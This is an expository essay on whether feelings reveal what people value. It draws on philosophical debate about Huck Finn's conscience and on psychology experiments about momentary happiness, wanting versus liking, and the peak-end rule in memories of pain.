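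Bennett emphasizes that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck never thinks that slavery might be wrong or that he owes something to a friend. He just feels sick. But Nomy Arpaly argues that during the journey Huck has been noticing evidence that Jim is a person like him, without ever thinking it through (Clarke, 2020, *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*). On this view, his reluctance is a response to good reasons that he couldn't state.

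An observer who acted on Huck's considered opinion would have handed Jim over. Huck disowns his sympathy much as the mother in Watson's example disowns her urge to drown her child, so a rule of ignoring disowned feelings would exclude both. This is a problem for using reflection alone to determine what people value, at least when someone's reflection consists of repeating what his town taught him, as Huck's does.

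But Clarke thinks both philosophers give Huck's feelings too much credit. When Jim talks about getting his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them, not for the children. Later in the book, slave hunters capture Jim, and Huck goes along when his friend Tom Sawyer turns the rescue into a game that lasts three weeks. The boys hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked.

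Clarke also offers a rival explanation of the scene on the river. Huck may have sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other enslaved people, without recognizing him as an equal. Clarke thinks this explains Huck's lie as well as Arpaly's account does. If so, the lie doesn't support one explanation over the other. It shows that Huck cares about Jim, but an observer would have to see how he treats Jim in other situations to know what sort of caring it is.

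Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their feelings. For example, a mother may have to hand her sick, frightened baby to the doctor despite her sympathy for it. He thinks people need principles for times when their sympathies fail, but should revise a principle when they can't bear what it leads to. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist.

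Bennett's darkest case is Heinrich Himmler, who oversaw the murder of millions of people and suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. Himmler's physician attributed these symptoms to a divided mind, and Bennett agrees, seeing a conflict between Himmler's sympathies and his principles. If they are right, his physical reactions were morally better than his principles. But anyone who used those reactions to predict his actions would have been badly wrong.

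### The demand for reasons

Suppose someone says that a remark was offensive and, when asked how he knows, answers that it made him angry. Most people would want to know why it made him angry, what the speaker said and what the speaker meant. Mitchell contrasts this with looking at an oak in a park, where "why do you see that as a tree?" would be a very odd question. Brady concludes that an emotion can't end a chain of justification, because it always needs reasons of its own. And if the facts about the remark justify both the anger and the belief that it was offensive, the anger seems to contribute nothing. Deonna and Teroni compare emotions on this view to a messenger, who passes on the sender's evidence without adding any.

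Brady's second argument is that treating an emotion as a reason is circular. On a popular account of value words, calling a dog dangerous is partly saying that fear of it is appropriate. If my fear were a reason to believe that the dog is dangerous, it would also be a reason to believe that my fear is appropriate.

Milona suggests that perceptualists could deny that emotions have reasons. On this view, strictly speaking, everyone is always angry for no reason, and the reasons people give are reasons for the beliefs and choices that led to their anger. This preserves the analogy with sight, but it makes a lot of ordinary talk false. Mitchell answers the charge of circularity by saying that the reason for believing a dog is dangerous is how the dog appears to the frightened person, not the fact that the person is frightened. This avoids the circle, but it helps only if fear can reveal danger,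 which Brady doubts.

Mitchell has a better reply to the first argument. At Mary's funeral, nobody asks Jane why she is sad that Mary is dead, partly out of good manners, but also because Jane could hardly say more than that it is sad. So emotions don't always invite a demand for reasons. Mitchell thinks they often do because they can go wrong in so many ways, as when someone fears a harmless house spider. A critic might say that the mourners already know that losing a close relative is bad, so Jane's grief justifies nothing. Mitchell responds that her grief expresses something more personal, that Mary's death is bad *for Jane*. This seems right, but it is largely a fact about what Jane cares about, so it does little to show that fear can justify a belief about a bull.

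Brady's arguments have little force against an observer who only wants to know what someone cares about. An emotion adds nothing for people who already know what it indicates, but the observer doesn't know that yet. The man who gets angry at the child has no good reason to be angry, but his anger still reveals that he minds looking old. Using emotions as evidence in this way isn't circular either. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes being susceptible to emotions about it, so an emotion is a symptom of valuing in roughly the way that a sneeze is a symptom of hay fever, though both can have other causes.

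Comparing a person's reactions across situations helps to rule out wrong explanations of any one reaction. Deonna and Teroni describe a woman who gets angry when someone steps on her foot. She would also be angry if someone pushed her around or read her private emails, but not if the person had stepped on her by accident or apologized at once. They use this pattern to argue that her anger is a response to offense, even if she never thinks about offense beforehand. An observer could use the same pattern to infer that she cares more about how people treat her than about her foot.

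### When feeling and judgement disagree

A feeling and a judgement conflict only if they concern the same question. A woman's fear of flying gives her no reason to doubt that she wants to see her sister, because the fear isn't about her sister. A father can be right that his evening was unpleasant and that it was worth having.

When a feeling and a judgement do answer the same question, a conflict between them should lower trust in both, and more in whichever is usually less reliable. As an invented example, suppose that on some kind of yes-or-no question a person's feelings are right 70% of the time and their judgements 90% of the time, with independent errors. Only the judgement is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only the feeling is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. So when they disagree, the judgement is right with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, and the feeling with probability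 21%. Huck's feelings about how to treat Jim were probably more reliable than his judgement, so in his case the conflict should lower trust in the judgement more.

Nobody has such figures for a real person, but there are signs that a feeling deserves less trust. One is that something unrelated could have produced it, such as medication, an example from Tappolet. Another is that the feeling stays the same whatever the facts are. Deonna and Teroni mention an irascible man, whose anger is poor evidence of offense even if he hasn't noticed that he is irascible. His anger is also poor evidence of what he cares about, since he would have been angry anyway. Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, argues that emotions justify beliefs about value only when they come from a learned emotional competence, and that reliability isn't enough. An observer has less reason to require this competence,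 because a reliable sign is useful however the person acquired it.

A judgement deserves less trust when the person has taken it over from others and never tested it against cases, as with Huck's belief that he ought to turn Jim in. The same is true if the person came up with the judgement to defend a feeling. A man who gets angry and then searches his memory for earlier slights may end up with such a judgement, and its agreement with his anger is hardly independent support. Agreement also gives little independent support when the feeling and the judgement come from the same upbringing. When Huck pities the man who owns Jim's children, his sympathy and his conscience agree because he learned both in a town that kept slaves.

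## Laboratory experiments on momentary happiness, reward and choice

Huck's feelings are hard to interpret partly because nobody can ask him what he expected or put him on the river again with one detail changed. Researchers can do both in gambling experiments. They set the prizes and the odds, ask participants how they feel after every few bets, and check whether the answers vary with the prizes, the odds or both.

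### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices each in a brain scanner. Each choice was between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. One choice, for example, was between nothing and a gamble that would win 65p or lose 36p. After every two or three choices, people moved a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy" to show how they felt at that moment. No prize was more than £3, but consecutive ratings typically differed by 17 points on a 100-point scale.

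The participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average. Yet their average happiness was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. To explain what the ratings did follow, the researchers fitted this equation to each person's answers:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Here t is the current trial, and each sum runs over every trial j up to and including it.

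- w₀ is the person's baseline, from which the rest of the equation moves them up or down.
- CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. Otherwise it is zero.
- EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person took that instead. For the gamble above it is the average of +65p and −36p, or 14.5p.
- RPE is the reward prediction error, the result of the gamble minus its expected value. Winning the 65p gives +50.5p, and losing the 36p gives −50.5p.
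- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of a pound won just now.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that describe how strongly the person reacts to each quantity.

All three weights were positive on average, and w₂ was smaller than w₃. It follows that high expectations make people less happy once they know the result. For a gamble with result R, the last two terms add up to

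w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV

and because w₃ is the larger weight, a higher EV makes the total smaller. Ending up with nothing therefore makes people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2.

The equation explained 47% of the variation in people's ratings on average. People might have been just reporting how well they were doing in the game, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the running total always on screen, and the results were much the same. In another version, they hid the results of half the gambles. A promising gamble still made people happier, even when they never found out whether they had won. The pattern also held among 18,420 unpaid people who played a version on their phones.

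Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, 2021) independently repeated the experiment with 50 people and mostly confirmed the results. The equation did about as well in two later studies by Hur, Heffner and colleagues (*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, 2024), where it explained 53% and 55% of the variation. In those studies, people with more symptoms of depression had lower baselines. So if one person is gloomier than another after the same win, the difference may not be evidence of how much either of them wanted it.

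### An unexpected raise

Suppose Ana expects no raise and gets 500, while Ben expects 5,000 and gets 4,000. The prediction error is +500 for Ana and −1,000 for Ben, so the news pleases her and disappoints him. Both would still prefer the raise of 4,000, but an observer who saw only their faces would conclude that 500 is the better raise, or that Ana cares more about money.

In the equation, having had something to look forward to also adds to Ben's happiness. Suppose (with invented weights) that Ana and Ben each gain one point of happiness for every 100 of surprise and half a point for every 100 of expected money. Ana's news puts her 5 points above her baseline. Ben's news lowers his happiness by 10 points, but his hopes added 25 points when he formed them. If five other things have happened to him since, only 25 × 0.61⁵, or about 2 points, are left, so he is about 8 points below his baseline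 when he opens the letter. If he had formed his hopes moments before the news, as people do in the experiment, he would be 15 points above his baseline and happier than Ana.

An observer who knew that Ben expected a raise of 5,000 could correct for that expectation. At one point per 100, a drop of 10 points means that the raise fell short by 1,000, so it was 4,000. But the correction requires knowing Ben's expectations and his personal weights, and an observer usually knows neither about a stranger.

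Anyone who wanted to make people happier by this measure could do it by lowering their expectations. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that has to announce a one-hour delay. If it first warned passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, the equation predicts that the average passenger would end up better off emotionally than if there had been no announcement at all. The passengers would still rather leave on time. (The researchers add that the warning might have other costs for the airline.)

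### Two racing cars

Most gambling experiments do not separate the surprise of winning from the size of the prize. Blain and Rutledge (2020) did so in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. They asked 75 people to choose repeatedly between two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, from 10 to 80, but people had to learn from experience how likely each car was to win. Everyone played two versions of 80 races each. In the stable version, one car won 80% of the time throughout. In the volatile version, the cars' chances of winning were swapped every 20 races. The points on offer were unrelated to which car was more likely to win.

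People took both the odds and the points into account when they chose. The model that best described their choices was

P(choosing car 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(φΔP + (1 − φ)ΔR)))

where ΔP is the difference between the cars' estimated chances of winning, ΔR is the difference between their prizes on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. The weight on the odds, φ, averaged 0.57 in the stable version and 0.44 in the volatile one, so the odds and the prize mattered about equally. When the car with the worse odds offered enough points to be the better bet, people chose it 61% of the time in the stable version and 76% in the volatile one.

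After each race, the model updates the estimated chance of the chosen car:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the probability prediction error, which measures how surprising it was to win or lose. The ordinary reward prediction error is the number of points won minus the number expected. Suppose someone thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. The probability error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for any prize. The reward error is 80 − 64 = 16 if the prize was 80 points, but only 10 − 8 = 2 if it was 10 points. The bigger win should therefore lift happiness eight times as much if happiness follows the reward error, but by the same amount if it follows the probability error.

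They felt more or less the same. Blain and Rutledge compared the probability and reward models using the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that is lower for models that fit better and use fewer parameters. The probability model scored lower by 399 in the stable version and by 240 in the volatile one. In the stable version, it explained 50% of the variation in happiness, while the reward model explained 38%. In the volatile version, the figures were 44% and 39%. Adding the estimated chance of winning to the probability model raised its figures to 58% in the stable version and 62% in the volatile one.

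But a model that counted recent wins and losses, and ignored how likely they had been, did almost exactly as well as this improved model. It was slightly worse in the stable version and slightly better in the volatile one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that prize size had little effect on happiness more strongly than the claim that surprise affected it.

Someone who saw only the happiness ratings would have concluded that these people didn't care how many points they won, although they had accepted worse odds to win more. That conclusion may have been right. Blain and Rutledge told people to collect as many points as they could, and report paying them £10 for taking part. Someone might have gone for the 80 points because they were told to, and been pleased only that their car came first. In that case, the choices show what people were trying to do in the game, and the feelings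 may be the better guide to what they cared about.

Blain and Rutledge suggest instead that happiness followed what people had to learn, and they had nothing to learn about the prizes because these were shown on the screen. They expect happiness to follow prize size in tasks where people must discover it. However, the earlier gambling task also displayed all the amounts and odds, and happiness still reflected the money. An observer would need to know in advance which kind of situation a person was in, and nobody has a rule for that yet.

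Small stakes limit what any of these experiments can show. A £3 prize doesn't pay the rent or let anyone leave a bad job, so most of what makes money valuable is missing. Blain and Rutledge told people to treat the ends of the happiness scale as the extremes for the experiment, so "very happy" meant very happy by the standards of a car-racing game. They cite one study with more at stake, in which students' emotions depended on how their exam results differed from what they had expected. Researchers can use surveys to ask people to choose between whole lives, but those choices are hypothetical.

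### Concerns other than money

Feelings are better evidence when researchers compare one person's reactions to different events. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) first asked 47 people to divide £2 or £3 between themselves and another player. The division was secret, so generosity couldn't improve anyone's reputation. Later, each person and a partner received separate results from the same gambles. On average, people were less happy when the results were unequal, even if they were the one who had won.

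Some people were happier when their partner won than when their partner lost. When dividing money in secret, they gave away 30% on average, while people who were less happy when their partner won gave away 10%. This is good evidence that reactions can reveal a value, because the feelings matched a private choice about real money in a different task. But the link took careful measurement to find, because about 90% of what the researchers' model explained came from people's own results rather than their partner's. Someone who watched a generous person react to one or two gambles would mostly have seen whether that person had just won.

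Happiness ratings might also show how much people value things that have no price. Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, point out that economic statistics leave out activities such as cooking and looking after children at home. They developed a way to estimate the emotional value of an experience from happiness ratings. One of their examples is playing a musical instrument without a mistake, which can please someone who earns nothing from it.

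It is still easy to attribute a feeling to the wrong concern. Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, ran two experiments, with 40 and 44 people, in which either the participant or a partner chose between a safe option and a lottery for both of them. Participants felt worse about a lottery that went badly for the partner if they had chosen it themselves, but who had chosen made no difference when it went well for the partner. The researchers interpret the extra unhappiness as guilt, though they didn't ask participants which emotion they felt.

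The partner lost just as much whoever made the choice, so an observer who didn't know who had made it would misjudge how much the participant cared about the partner's winnings. As in Scherer's theory, the feeling depends on both who caused the event and whether it did harm.

### Mood as momentum

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, suggest that it is useful for happiness to depend much more on surprise than on how much a person has, because mood then tracks whether things are getting better or worse. They imagine an animal that feeds from many fruit trees. After good weather, all the trees bear more fruit, but an animal that learned about each tree separately would be slow to notice. If a few pleasant surprises put the animal in a good mood, and the mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, the animal will raise its expectations more quickly.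 A bad mood likewise helps it lower its expectations when winter is coming.

If this is right, the animal could be in a better mood in spring, when fruit is scarce but increasing, than in late summer, when it is plentiful but declining. A woman whose business has just escaped bankruptcy may be more cheerful than a much richer competitor who has had a flat year. Her mood is evidence that things are improving for her, but it doesn't show whether she would rather have the competitor's business.

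Moods can also distort choices. Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to play one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then learned a second set with similar odds. Later they chose between machines from the two sets. Among people who reported being emotionally unstable, those who had won on the wheel preferred the second set, which they had played in a good mood, and those who had lost preferred the first. An observer might treat a player's smile at a machine and later choice of it as two separate pieces of evidence that the machine was good, even though the wheel's outcome had caused both.

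Eldar and colleagues suspect that this process sometimes escalates. A bad mood makes events seem worse than they are, which leads to more disappointments and a still worse mood. They suggest that such a spiral could contribute to depression. Someone caught in it might react badly to a meal or a visit from friends that they would have enjoyed a month earlier.

### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think that the brain has one system for wanting a reward and another for liking it. They use "liking" to mean the pleasure of having the reward and "wanting" to mean a pull towards it, which the sight of the reward or a reminder of it can set off, sometimes without the person's knowledge. Liking is close to what Kahneman and colleagues call experienced utility, while wanting helps determine decision utility. Wanting and liking usually occur together, so the evidence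 for separating them comes from unusual cases.

Much of the evidence comes from rats. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats make similar faces. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount experiments by Berridge which suggested that the brain chemical dopamine does not produce pleasure, contrary to what most researchers believed in the 1980s. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never chose to eat or drink, but they licked their lips as normal when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat more but show no more signs of pleasure.

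Licking the lips might be a reflex that involves no pleasure, so evidence from people who can describe their feelings is important. In several studies, when researchers suppressed people's dopamine, they wanted rewards less but liked them as much as before. Some patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, become apathetic about rewards but still give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. An observer who judged only by what these patients sought out would wrongly conclude that they no longer enjoyed milkshakes.

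Hedonic hotspots are small areas of the brain that can intensify pleasure. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several that researchers have found by stimulating rats' brains and watching the animals' faces. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* argues that the brain's circuits for liking are smaller and more fragile than its circuits for wanting, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. If so, people will often pursue things harder than the resulting pleasure justifies.

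This work is in some tension with the happiness equation. Dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, and prediction errors affect happiness, which might suggest that dopamine makes people happy after all. Blain and Rutledge mention a study in which a drug that boosts dopamine made small wins as pleasing as larger ones. But the 2014 experiment did not find that activity in the striatum, a brain area that receives dopamine, accounted for the link between prediction errors and happiness. Also, a person's answer to "How happy are you at this moment?" may include hope and excitement about the next gamble, which are closer to wanting than to liking.

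The separation between wanting and liking matters most in addiction. Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more sensitive to the drug and to reminders of it, which can last for years and makes them want the drug more and more, even if they like it no better than before, or less. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their behavior showed an attraction to cocaine that their feelings and their own account of their choices did not, but it would be strange to say that they valued a dose they couldn't detect.

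Other researchers think that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape the misery of withdrawal. If that were the only reason, their choices would still be a fair guide to how they felt, since the drug would make them feel better than going without it. Robinson and Berridge agree that escaping withdrawal motivates many people, but they argue that it can't explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, or why people get addicted to cocaine, which often causes only mild withdrawal. They also mention that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to have one. If the craving came only from going without nicotine, it should build up throughout the flight.

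For someone who wants to quit a drug they no longer enjoy, pleasure is a better guide to what they value than their pursuit of the drug, but it can mislead when they first try it. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Someone's enjoyment of their first dose accurately reflects how it feels, but not the risk of addiction.

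## Experiments on the peak-end rule and duration neglect

When people decide whether to repeat an experience, they usually have to rely on their memory of it. Someone choosing between two dentists, for example, thinks back to which visit was worse. In the early 1990s, Daniel Kahneman and several colleagues began to compare such memories with what people had reported feeling at the time. They found that people's feelings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted their memories well, a pattern now known as the peak-end rule. How long the experience had lasted made little difference to their memories, which the researchers called duration neglect.

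### Film clips

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students plotless films. Some were pleasant, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and others were horrible, such as one of an amputation. Each film had a short version of about half a minute and a long version roughly three times as long. Every student saw the long version of some films and the short version of others. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt. After each film, they marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall.

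For the pleasant films, a student's overall ratings correlated 0.77 on average with how they felt at the most intense moment, 0.70 with how they felt in the last ten seconds, and only 0.13 with the length of the film. For the unpleasant films, the figures were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.25. Length seems to have mattered for the unpleasant films only because people felt worse as the films went on. When the researchers controlled for the peak and the end, the correlation with length was −0.02.

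One film showed waves breaking on a beach. The long version had over a minute of extra footage. Students enjoyed the waves less and less during this footage but on average still felt better than neutral. They rated the film 45 out of 100, while students who saw the short version rated it 51. Only 16 students saw each version, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra pleasure improved the rating.

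In a second experiment, 96 other students watched the films and then ranked them to help the researchers make one video as pleasant as possible and another with as little unpleasantness as possible. Among students who didn't know about the ranking in advance, the films' length correlated only about 0.1 with their rankings. These students also ranked a film of a puppy playing with a flower higher, and a film of waves lower, than students who had known. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that the students who hadn't known were ranking the idea of a puppy rather than the experience of watching one. In the first experiment, viewers of the long puppy film felt slightly worse than neutral by the end.

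### A hand in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would act on such memories. In the short trial, 32 male students each held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the researchers gradually warmed the water by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but most students felt less pain as the water warmed. When asked which trial they wanted to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though the short one would have caused them less pain in total.

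The students also reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and it then fell by about 2.7 during the long trial's extra half minute. The long trial was chosen by 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, but by only 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. The peak-end rule predicts this difference, because for those 11 students the two trials had about the same worst moment and ending.

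Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, though six thought the shorter one had and nine reported no difference. But their choices correlated only weakly with how they compared the durations (0.16) and strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80). One student compared the durations and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

An economist who inferred the students' preferences from their choices would conclude that the long trial was better, and so would an interviewer who asked about their memories. But their choices and memories are not independent evidence, because the students chose by consulting their memories. Only the ratings they gave at the time show that the long trial contained more pain. The man with amnesia and two toasters was in a similar position, but these students had normal memories and were choosing between two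 trials they had done within the past hour.

### Adding up the moments

Suppose a patient rates the pain of a medical procedure once a minute and gives it 4, 6 and 8, for a total of 18. The peak-end rule averages the worst rating and the last one. Both are 8, so the rule predicts that the patient will remember the procedure as an 8.

| Ratings | Sum | Average of all ratings | Average of peak and end |
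|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| 4, 6, 8, 5 | 23 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| 4, 6, 8, 7 | 25 | 6.25 | 7.5 |

Adding a minute of pain rated 5 raises the total from 18 to 23 but lowers the average of the peak and final ratings from 8 to 6.5. Under the peak-end rule, the patient should remember the experience as less bad despite having suffered more.

This memory is mistaken only if more total pain makes the procedure worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman defend adding up pain with the example of a patient who needs a painful injection every day. If nine injections differ from seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth, then the pain of the injections adds up. They also state a weaker rule, temporal monotonicity: adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse, and adding pleasure can only make it better. The weaker rule is enough for the cold-water experiment, because the long trial contained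 everything in the short trial plus more pain.

Calculating a total requires more assumptions. A rating of 5 must mean the same amount of pain in the first minute as in the fortieth, and the step from 2 to 3 must be as big as the step from 7 to 8. Zero must mean no pain, because if a patient rates ordinary comfort as 1, every extra minute adds a point of pain that isn't there. Each minute must count equally, and the ratings must include everything that matters, such as any after-effects. In 1992, Carol Varey and Kahneman asked people to judge other people's discomfort from lists of ratings. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) reproduces the instructions, which told participants to assume that the raters had used the scale consistently and that the discomfort had no after-effects, assumptions a doctor can't make about real patients.

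Some researchers doubt that these assumptions usually hold. The worry in *Back to Kahneman* about whether episodes are independent applies here too. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) agree that the most important part of an experience may be what gave it meaning, as when a man remembers a trip as the one on which he proposed to his wife. Anyone who thinks the proposal matters more than the same amount of pleasure spread over several lunches will reject the assumption that each minute counts equally. Fredrickson and Kahneman also mention versions of the sum in which some moments count more than others or extra time counts for less and less. But it is hard to see how these points would justify choosing the long cold-water trial, since the extra half minute had no special meaning and still hurt.

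### Colonoscopies

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied pain outside the laboratory, in 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, a treatment that uses shock waves to break up stones in the body. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged the total amount. Their judgements were strongly related to their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes, but duration had no detectable effect on patients' judgements. The doctors and nurses, who judged each patient's discomfort separately, also neglected duration.

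*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether changing the end of a procedure changes the memory of it, using a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. Patients didn't know which group they were in. Those who had the modified procedure reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 out of 10, against 2.5) and afterwards rated the total discomfort slightly lower (4.4 against 4.9). They also ranked the colonoscopy as less unpleasant relative to seven other experiences, such as two days in bed with the flu.

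The effect on behavior was less clear. Over about the next five years, 53% of patients in the modified group had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the modified group, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 96%. The difference came mainly from patients with few medical reasons to return.

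The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending gives patients a better memory of the procedure, but weaker evidence that they remember a procedure with more total pain as less painful. The modified procedures were only 0.8 minutes longer on average (27.6 minutes against 26.8), and the average pain during them happened to be slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying duration by average pain, a rough measure of total pain, gives about 97 for the modified group and 99 for the other, which suggests that the two groups suffered about the same amount overall.

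### Peak and end, or just the average?

In the same trial, patients' average pain during the procedure predicted their memories of it better than either the peak or the end did. Average pain correlated 0.56 with their later ratings of total discomfort, compared with 0.44 for pain at the worst moment, 0.33 for pain in the last three minutes, and 0.10 for the procedure's duration.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, found something similar across 174 effect sizes from studies of how people look back on experiences, including ordinary workdays. The peak and end together correlated 0.581 with people's later evaluations, accounting for about a third of the variation. They predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment, or whether things had been getting better or worse. Duration had essentially no effect.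 But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end.

The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people rely on the peak and end. Someone who judges an experience by the average of all its moments also neglects duration, since ten minutes of pain rated 6 and an hour of pain rated 6 have the same average.

It is hard to tell which rule people follow because the peak, the end and the average are usually correlated. Suppose three patients rate their pain as 1, 2, 1, as 4, 5, 4, and as 7, 8, 7. Their plain averages are about 1.33, 4.33 and 7.33, and their peak-end averages are 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5. Each peak-end average is a sixth of a point higher than the plain average, so the two would predict the patients' memories equally well. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's first experiment, the peak and the end correlated 0.91 with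 each other for the unpleasant films. The researchers also calculated students' average feelings during each film, but found that these averages added no new information.

To separate the rules, researchers need experiences for which they make opposite predictions. In the last row of the table above, an extra minute at 7 should make the experience seem better in memory to someone who follows the peak-end rule and worse to someone who averages. Liersch and McKenzie give a similar example and point out that doctors who lengthen a procedure to improve patients' memories of it could make some patients worse off.

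The average may also do better when an experience is more varied than holding a hand in cold water. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) had 40 students watch a virtual-reality film from the point of view of an android. The two scientists who brought it to life are delighted at first, but then one kills the other and starts to erase the android's mind. The average of the students' ratings of separate scenes predicted their overall rating better than the peak and end did. However, the students rated the scenes after the film ended, so this average may itself reflect how they remembered it.

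### When duration counts

People neglect duration even when they don't need to rely on memory. In Varey and Kahneman's experiment, participants could see every rating on the page, but they still judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less bad than one rated 2, 5, 8. Liersch and McKenzie repeated the experiment with 113 students and showed some of them bar charts instead of lists of numbers. Students who saw lists mostly neglected duration, and their ratings of how bad an episode was rose only from 45 to 48 out of 100 as its length increased from 15 to 35 minutes. Students who saw bar charts rated longer episodes clearly worse.

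Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which rule best described each student. With ordinary lists, 59% averaged all the ratings, 19% averaged the peak and end, and 5% added. With bar charts, adding was the most common strategy, at 37%. Yet the two averaging rules fitted the group's average judgements of the lists almost equally well. Analysing only group averages may therefore make the peak-end rule seem more common than it is.

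With the charts, students apparently took duration into account only because they were judging how much of the chart was shaded, so their responses don't show how much people really care about duration. Every chart had room for 50 minutes, and a short episode left most of it blank. When the researchers cut off the blank part in a second experiment, students partly neglected duration again. They used whatever method was easiest for each format.

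Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein think some duration neglect comes from the questions researchers ask. When someone asks how painful a colonoscopy was, it is normal to describe the worst part, just as someone who asks how hot the soup was isn't asking how much there was. In one of their experiments, participants said whether they would accept pain in exchange for payment, and duration clearly affected their answers. Kahneman objected that each participant had gone through many episodes of different lengths, which drew attention to length, whereas in life people usually evaluate events one at a time. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that people often weigh duration against other things, for example when they choose a route home or a time to go to the supermarket.

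Both sides may be right, but about different experiences. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore duration when they have nothing to compare it with, but can take it into account when the experience is familiar. A commuter knows that 50 minutes is a long drive home, but someone having a first colonoscopy may not know whether 25 minutes is long.

Ariely and Loewenstein also object that most of the colonoscopy patients were sedated, which can distort the sense of time. In Redelmeier and Kahneman's study, only 17% of patients had no drugs. Kahneman replied that the patients still felt plenty of pain, with peaks averaging 7.7 out of 10, and that a prompt every 60 seconds should have helped them keep track of time. The doctors, who were not sedated, also neglected duration. In the later trial, duration correlated only 0.01 with remembered discomfort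 among the roughly 75 unsedated patients, which supports Kahneman.

None of these experiments shows what happens over months or years. Fredrickson and Kahneman wonder whether prisoners who gradually get used to prison might look back on a long sentence as less bad than a short one.

### A mistake or a preference?

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water.

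In other cases, giving extra weight to the end may be reasonable. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which students talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. The students' overall view of the relationship closely matched how they had felt in the last conversation if they believed they would not talk again, but not if they expected to continue on another day. The last conversation was equally recent for both groups, so it seems to have mattered because it was an ending. It is hard to argue that slightly warmer water changes what an experience means to someone, but how two people part can affect what their time together meant to them.

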